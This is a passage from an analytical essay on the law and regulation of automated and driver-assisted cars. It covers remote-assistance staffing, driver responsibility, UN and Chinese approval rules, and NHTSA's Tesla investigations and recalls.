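Waymo explained three days later that its cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm this. The cars had crossed more than 7,000 unlit junctions that day. They sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. Waymo said it had introduced these checks out of caution when its service was smaller, and that it would update the software to recognise a widespread power cut.

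The delay was probably not the fault of any individual worker. Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in early 2026 that about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide at any one time, for some 3,000 cars. Suppose each needs 20 seconds to answer a question and 300 questions arrive every minute (both figures are invented). Together, 70 people can answer 210 questions a minute, so the queue grows by 90 a minute. After ten minutes, a taxi with a new question has to wait in the street for more than four minutes, even if every worker performs perfectly.

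Responsibility therefore belongs to the people who decided when Waymo's cars should request help and how many staff to provide. They could have foreseen that a power cut would make many cars request the same check at once. Their caution counts in their favour, since a car that wrongly drives through a dark junction can kill someone. But the checks made the service depend on staff who could not keep up, and Waymo had presumably not tested it against a large enough power cut.

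The British act would divide responsibility for these decisions between two parties. The authorised entity would be responsible if a car requests help too often or waits in a bad place, and the licensed operator would be responsible for having too few staff. One company could hold both roles, in which case the regulator would not have to argue over which party was at fault. In Germany, the keeper would have to ensure that the technical supervision worked.

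California had no noncompliance notices at the time. If the same thing happened now, the police could send one for each car that broke a traffic rule by blocking a junction. Separate notices would describe one planning failure poorly, so the department would have to look at them together.

A wrong answer is easier to trace to one person than a delay is. Suppose a worker has to tell a taxi whether a police officer is waving it through a junction. If the worker misreads a blurry picture and answers yes, and the taxi hits a pedestrian, the mistake helped cause the crash, and a worker who was careless may be personally liable. But the worker had a few seconds and a poor view, much like a supervising driver facing a silent failure. A company that blames the worker without asking why the picture was blurry, or why the car did not detect the pedestrian, makes the worker a moral crumple zone.

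Under China's draft, the manufacturer could try to avoid responsibility for the violation by proving that a taxi company's employee, not the automated driving, had caused it. The argument looks weak because the car sent the question as part of its automated driving. But the draft does not mention remote staff or taxi operators, and a taxi company may not have built its own cars. A provision making the operator responsible for its staff would avoid the dispute.

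### Drivers who think their car drives itself

All these rules depend on a sharp distinction between driver assistance and automated driving. The human is responsible for the driving when the system only assists, but a company or an insurer takes on some or all of that responsibility when the driving is automated. China's draft defines automated driving as performing the whole driving task in set conditions, and driver assistance as performing part of it. Article 95 treats a car that has only driver assistance as an ordinary car.

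Suppose the driver in the invented case wrongly believed that his Level 2 car had taken over the job of watching the road. The dealer had praised its "intelligent driving" when he bought it, and it had steered him around thousands of bends without trouble. His belief would not make him a user-in-charge or make the manufacturer the driver in any of these countries. If the car hits the motorcyclist, he has the same legal duties as a driver who understood the system.

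There are good reasons to keep the driver's duty in place despite a mistaken belief about the system. The motorcyclist is in the same danger whatever the driver believes, and somebody has to watch the road. If a mistaken belief removed the duty, drivers would have a reason not to read the manual, and any of them could claim afterwards to have misunderstood. The police can also check which system a car has much more easily than what its driver believed.

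Zheng Fei told Sixth Tone that the distinction also protects consumers, by letting them judge what their car can do and what they are responsible for. This only works if they know about the distinction, because a Level 2 car and a Level 3 car may behave identically for an hour on the motorway, and drivers can't tell the legal difference from how the car drives. Another law professor, Zheng Zhifeng, told Liu that overconfident users of assistance systems have failed to take over in emergencies and had serious accidents. He expects the draft to help by preventing false or exaggerated advertising.

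Article 102 of the Chinese draft may be worded too narrowly. It requires makers and importers of automated-driving vehicles to train owners, supply clear manuals and videos, and describe truthfully the conditions in which automated driving works. Their advertising must be consistent with those conditions. But a company that sells only driver assistance does not make automated-driving vehicles, so the article does not clearly apply to it, although general advertising law does. Such a company's customers are the most likely to mistake their cars for automated-driving vehicles. Since Level 2 cars are far more common in China than Level 3 cars, the draft would do more good if its duties to inform and train also covered driver assistance.

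Britain deals with this more directly. When the relevant part of its act applies, companies will commit an offence if they market a car in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself safely without monitoring when the car isn't authorised to. The offence covers the right cars, but it doesn't excuse a driver whom the company misled.

Under the British act, a user keeps her immunity if the authorities withdraw or change her car's authorisation and she could not reasonably be expected to know. The buyer of a Level 2 car might ask why the act doesn't protect his mistake too, if it was just as reasonable. One answer is that the first user was right to rely on her car's authorisation until the authorities withdrew or changed it, whereas his car was never authorised to drive without him. Giving him full immunity would also leave nobody responsible for watching the road in a car that needs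 a driver to do so.

He can still deserve less blame. A court could hold that he had a duty to supervise the car but consider his belief when deciding whether he was reckless and how severely to punish him. It should ask where the belief came from. If he ignored repeated warnings, the mistake is largely his. If the salesperson told him that the car drives itself and nothing on the display contradicted this, much of the blame belongs to the company.

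Cars that offer both assistance and automation make the problem worse, because the driver's duties change with the mode. The commuter might press the wrong button, get Level 2 assistance and open her book. Under the British act she would not be a user-in-charge, because the authorised system was not on, even if she believed it was. Kyle Shanahan made a similar mistake about his Tesla. Lawmakers can fairly expect drivers to know which mode they are in only if manufacturers make the modes hard to confuse, for example by giving each its own sound and its own colour across the whole display, and by setting off an alarm if the driver starts reading in a mode that requires attention.

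## How regulators approve, correct and answer for automated cars

Holding a manufacturer responsible for a car's driving helps the motorcyclist in the invented case only after the collision. To protect him beforehand, someone outside the company has to check how the car drives, either before it goes on sale or soon enough afterwards to correct a fault. European and Chinese authorities mostly check before cars go on sale, while American authorities mostly check afterwards.

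### Two routes to the road

In the European Union, a public authority must test and approve a car model before anyone can buy it, a process called "type approval". China also approves models in advance, as it did with its first two Level 3 cars. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, as the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. By law, those standards must be specific and objective. That works well for brakes, because an inspector can measure stopping distance, but it is much harder to write such a standard for detecting motorcycles. No federal standard covers how well a Level 2 car monitors its driver.

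NHTSA mostly acts after something seems to have gone wrong. It investigates suspected defects and can order a recall if a defect poses an unreasonable risk, even in a car that meets every standard.

On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a few Cybercabs, taxis with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, into commercial service in Austin, Texas, and told NHTSA that it had certified them under the American system of self-certification. The same day, the agency opened an inquiry into the data behind that certification, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). It is asking how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards did not apply to such a car, a question a European authority would have asked before the cars carried passengers.

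Under the two routes, the same software can be awaiting approval in one country and already in use in another. In March 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, was still reviewing Tesla's application for Full Self-Driving, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation*. American drivers had been using it for years, and NHTSA was already investigating their crashes.

### What an approval authority examines

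For Level 2 cars, the main international rules are in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). UNECE is the United Nations commission that hosts talks on vehicle rules. An approval authority audits the manufacturer's documents and has the car tested on a track and on public roads, and the manufacturer must go on monitoring the system after sale. Three requirements bear on the motorcyclist's case:

- **Limits on use.** The manufacturer must describe the conditions in which the system works and say which of these limits the car can detect. If it cannot detect one, the manufacturer must convince the authority that this is safe.
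- **Driver monitoring.** The car must check the driver's hands, eyes or both, give warnings, and stop if the driver does not respond.
- **Controllability.** Whatever the system does, even when it fails, the driver must be able to correct it in time. The manufacturer might achieve this by limiting how sharply the system can steer.

The strictness of the regulation's requirements depends on their wording, so a car that turns towards a rider a second and a half before contact may not break the third requirement, even though it seems to. A system must meet a "shall" requirement in every relevant test, but it may not always be able to meet a "shall aim to" requirement. A "shall be designed to" requirement is hard to test directly, so the authority mainly examines the design. Controllability is a "shall be designed to" requirement. Avoiding collisions is a "shall aim to" requirement that applies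 only once the system detects a risk, so a car that never detects the motorcyclist does not break it. The authority would probably find the flaw only if the manufacturer had declared it or a tester had happened to put a motorcycle on a bend.

For Level 3 and above, the new UN rules use a "safety case", a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. In an invented example, a manufacturer claims that its car will not hit a stationary motorcycle at 80 km/h. It argues that the car detects motorcycles from at least 60 metres away and can stop in about 46 metres if it reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s². The evidence is a set of track tests, simulations and road recordings. A good examiner would ask whether any of the tests took place in low sun, and whether the simulated motorcycles look like real ones to the software.

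An automated driving system has to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. It could also protect motorcyclists better than a limit on the overall crash rate, because a system that rarely hits cars could meet that limit and still hit motorcycles that a careful driver would see and avoid.

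But the UN text sets no numerical threshold. It relies more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring after sale than on pass-or-fail tests, as a Japanese delegate said in a session reported in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This suits a technology that changes quickly, but it also makes the result depend on whether officials can find the weak point in a safety case that a much larger team of engineers wrote.

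### The rules in late 2026

The UN's vehicle forum adopted the new rules on 24 June 2026, along with changes to about ninety older regulations, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The two main texts are UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that recognise one another's approvals, and a Global Technical Regulation, for the parties to a separate agreement, including the United States and China. Each party decides how much of the Global Technical Regulation to put into its own law.

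Regulation 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. Under the formal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, countries have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, which was wrong for this regulation. The FIA, which represents motoring organisations, called the rules a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology" in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

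China told the UN working group that its national rules build on the draft and add more detailed provisions, according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026). China's mandatory standard takes effect in July 2027. The European Union has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022.

Sidley thinks the United States "almost certainly will not" copy the UN text into its regulations. In September the US Department of Transportation promised the country's first safety standards for how competently automated vehicles drive (*Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*). Those standards are still only planned, but the department is also removing older requirements. It has proposed allowing highly automated cars to have no brake pedal (Law360, *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*), which makes sense for a car with no driver.

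Members of Congress have also introduced bills. The SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated driving systems and replace differing state rules with a federal framework. In July, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a narrower bill to stop driverless cars from obstructing emergency services, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). Neither bill would do much to help people, such as motorcyclists, who are hit by Level 2 cars.

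### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA's longest attempt to correct a Level 2 system began in August 2021, after 11 crashes in which Teslas using driver assistance hit vehicles at emergency scenes. The agency first opened a preliminary evaluation to establish whether there was enough evidence to investigate further. In June 2022 it moved to an engineering analysis, a deeper study that can lead to a recall.

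NHTSA eventually reviewed 956 crashes. In 109 of them, it could tell how long the hazard had been visible. In 59 of those, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, which is usually long enough for an attentive driver to act. The agency said Tesla had combined a "weak driver engagement system" with automation that drivers could use almost anywhere, and that this led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. At least 13 of the crashes were fatal.

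In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States. It disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but agreed to the recall to resolve the investigation. Tesla updated the cars' software remotely to make warnings more prominent, add checks on the driver's attention, and suspend drivers who repeatedly failed those checks from using the steering feature. The update did not confine the feature to the motorways it was meant for.

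NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked. Updated cars had continued to crash, and the agency's first tests of them had raised concerns. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it. These facts do not prove that the recall failed, because some crashes would have happened even after a perfect update. To measure the recall's effect, NHTSA would need to compare crash rates before and after the update, which is difficult because it does not routinely collect data on how far the cars are driven.

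Software recalls reach millions of cars quickly and cheaply. They also make it easy for a company to add another warning instead of limiting where people can use a feature they paid for. The recall came 28 months after the investigation began and six years after the NTSB recommended such limits.

### The Full Self-Driving investigations

NHTSA is going through the same stages with Full Self-Driving. In October 2024 it began examining crashes in sun glare, fog and dust, which can blind the system's cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either did not detect that the cameras' view was impaired or warned the driver only just before impact. In further crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's answers, the software had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected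 it. These failures resemble the silent failure in the motorcyclist's case, and the poor visibility that causes them is common.

The fatal crash, in November 2023, was evidently the one that killed Johna Story in Arizona. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update the next day. Tesla's analysis was that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. When NHTSA wrote its summary, it did not know when Tesla had sent out the update or which cars had it. It also thought gaps in Tesla's records could have led to under-reporting.

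On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 cars (NHTSA, 2026). The analysis could provide the basis for a recall, according to Transport Topics. The engineering analysis of Autopilot lasted 18 months. At that pace, this one would end in September 2027.

According to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025), NHTSA began a separate investigation in October 2025 into 58 reports of traffic violations by Teslas, such as running red lights and changing into oncoming lanes. The reports included 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Including the visibility case, three investigations of the system were open in March 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

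### California and the name "Autopilot"

California's Department of Motor Vehicles licenses companies to make and sell cars in the state. In 2022 it accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". In December 2025 it announced that a judge had found the marketing deceptive and recommended suspending Tesla's manufacturing and sales licences for 30 days. The department put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla time to correct its marketing before it would halt sales.

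In February 2026 the department said that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. Tesla had already added the word "Supervised" to "Full Self-Driving", so the department took no further action against its licences and the halt did not happen.

Unlike the victims in Key Largo, the department did not need to show that an injured person had relied on the advertising. A regulator can therefore protect bystanders from misleading claims when private lawsuits cannot. But the case took about three and a half years, and Tesla could satisfy the department by changing its marketing without changing the car. Someone who bought a Tesla in 2021 and thinks of it as a "copilot", as George McGee did, may not think differently because the website has changed.

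### Approving a design that relies on attention

Regulators know that drivers supervise poorly. UN Regulation No 171 acknowledges that drivers are likely to trust a better Level 2 system more and watch it less closely. It also acknowledges that monitoring cannot directly detect a wandering mind, and that nobody can guarantee that drivers understand the instructions. Yet the regulation still relies on the driver's attention. It accepts that a system may not always comply with traffic rules, because the driver's involvement is "deemed to compensate for this".

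*A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (Calvert and Zgonnikov, 2025) reports on a workshop at Delft where 11 experts from universities, research institutes, industry and government discussed this problem. The participants agreed that drivers' control at Levels 2 and 3 is often not meaningful, because the task demands more than drivers can do and many do not understand the system. Driving tests still concentrate on handling an ordinary car. The participants added that naming somebody as liable does not settle who is really responsible, so the underlying problem may persist.

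The participants proposed assessing drivers throughout their driving lives, perhaps with simulators like those airline pilots use, and certifying cars continuously so that each software update is checked. Calvert and Zgonnikov's most useful conclusion is that regulators can no longer assess drivers and cars separately. A driver who passes every test and a car that meets every rule may together still fail to notice a motorcyclist.

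One workshop with eleven invited participants is weak evidence of how often control fails on the road, though simulator studies and crash investigations have similar findings. The paper also treats Level 3 users as supervisors who must remain constantly vigilant, whereas SAE International lets them stop watching until the car signals them to take over. The paper's criticism therefore applies best to Level 2.

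The main argument against stricter approval is that delay also kills people, because drivers cause deaths every day and people keep driving the old cars while a safer one awaits approval. The US transport department justifies cutting "red tape" partly by promising fewer road deaths. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, makes a similar argument about lawsuits and calls the industry that profits from crashes the biggest obstacle to safer cars.

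The reply is sound if the car really is safer, which is what the review is supposed to find out. On a simple model, a review saves lives overall if

q × c × H × T > (1 − q) × B × D

Here q is the chance that the system is dangerous, c is the chance that the review would discover this, H is the number of extra deaths a dangerous system would cause each year, and T is the number of years a regulator would otherwise take to correct it after sale. B is the number of lives a good system would save each year, and D is the length of the review in years.

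Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous system would kill 50 people a year, a good one would save 25, and a six-month review catches half of the dangerous ones. If correction after sale takes 28 months, as it did in the Autopilot recall, the review is worthwhile when the chance that a system is dangerous is above about 18 percent. If the regulator could correct the system within three months, that threshold rises to 67 percent. The American approach therefore depends heavily on fast correction, which NHTSA did not achieve with Autopilot.

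The objection to delay is strongest for driverless taxis with a good safety record, and weaker for supervised systems, whose benefit nobody has established. Regulators can also approve a system for only a few kinds of road at first and extend its limits as evidence arrives. If a regulator relies on drivers to catch a system's errors, it could first ask the manufacturer to prove that ordinary drivers do so, by testing them in a simulator with failures that trigger no warning.

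### Who holds the regulators to account

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* describes regulators as distant agents who can exert control over automated vehicles. If they have some control, they also have some responsibility. Officials who approve a Level 2 car after reading the warnings in Regulation No 171 understand the danger about as well as anyone, so they can't easily blame the driver later for not watching. An American official may not have approved the car, but leaving the design alone after reading hundreds of similar crash reports is also a decision.

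Type approval at least identifies the authority that made the decision, but it is less clear who must be competent to make it. Switzerland asked whether the new UN requirements on the competence of authorities would bind countries that accept an approval granted elsewhere, and the British delegate replied that they would apply only to the authority granting it. Accepting another country's approval saves work, but an official in the country where the motorcyclist is hurt may be unable to explain why the car was judged safe.

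Legislators can demand explanations from regulators. In June 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had independently checked Tesla's claims that Full Self-Driving was up to ten times safer than human driving. In their letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026), they object that Tesla compared its own crashes in which airbags went off with a national figure for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a broader category that includes many milder crashes. Tesla also counted a crash only if the system had been on within the previous five seconds, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. These are good objections, and a regulator that lets such figures stand makes it easier for drivers to trust the car too much. Two senators cannot force an agency to answer a letter, although a congressional committee can summon its officials.

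Courts do more to hold manufacturers to account than to hold regulators to account. In 1984 the US Supreme Court ruled that people could not sue the federal government over how its aviation agency had certified two aircraft that later caught fire, because deciding how thoroughly to check aircraft is a matter of policy. The same reasoning would probably protect NHTSA. This protection has some merit, since officials who feared a lawsuit over every crash might approve nothing. But it also means that NHTSA would not be liable for letting Tesla ignore the NTSB's advice on where drivers should use Autopilot, even though a jury can make Tesla pay damages for ignoring it.

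The NTSB is independent of NHTSA and can criticise it openly. After the Tempe crash, it recommended that NHTSA require companies testing automated cars to submit safety assessments, which were voluntary at the time. The NTSB cannot force NHTSA to follow its advice, so its influence depends on whether legislators, judges and the public read its reports.

Without details of the crashes, the public cannot judge whether NHTSA was right to wait, and many of those details are missing. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found the crashes in federal filings in November, but redactions limit what outsiders can learn from such records. The senators say Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts these details, and that NHTSA appears to have the power to reject its confidentiality claims.

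Anyone can ask NHTSA to investigate a defect. In September 2026 a petitioner sent it three video links and alleged that Tesla's robotaxis were speeding in school zones, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). The agency is now deciding whether to grant the petition. If it refuses, the law requires it to publish its reasons.
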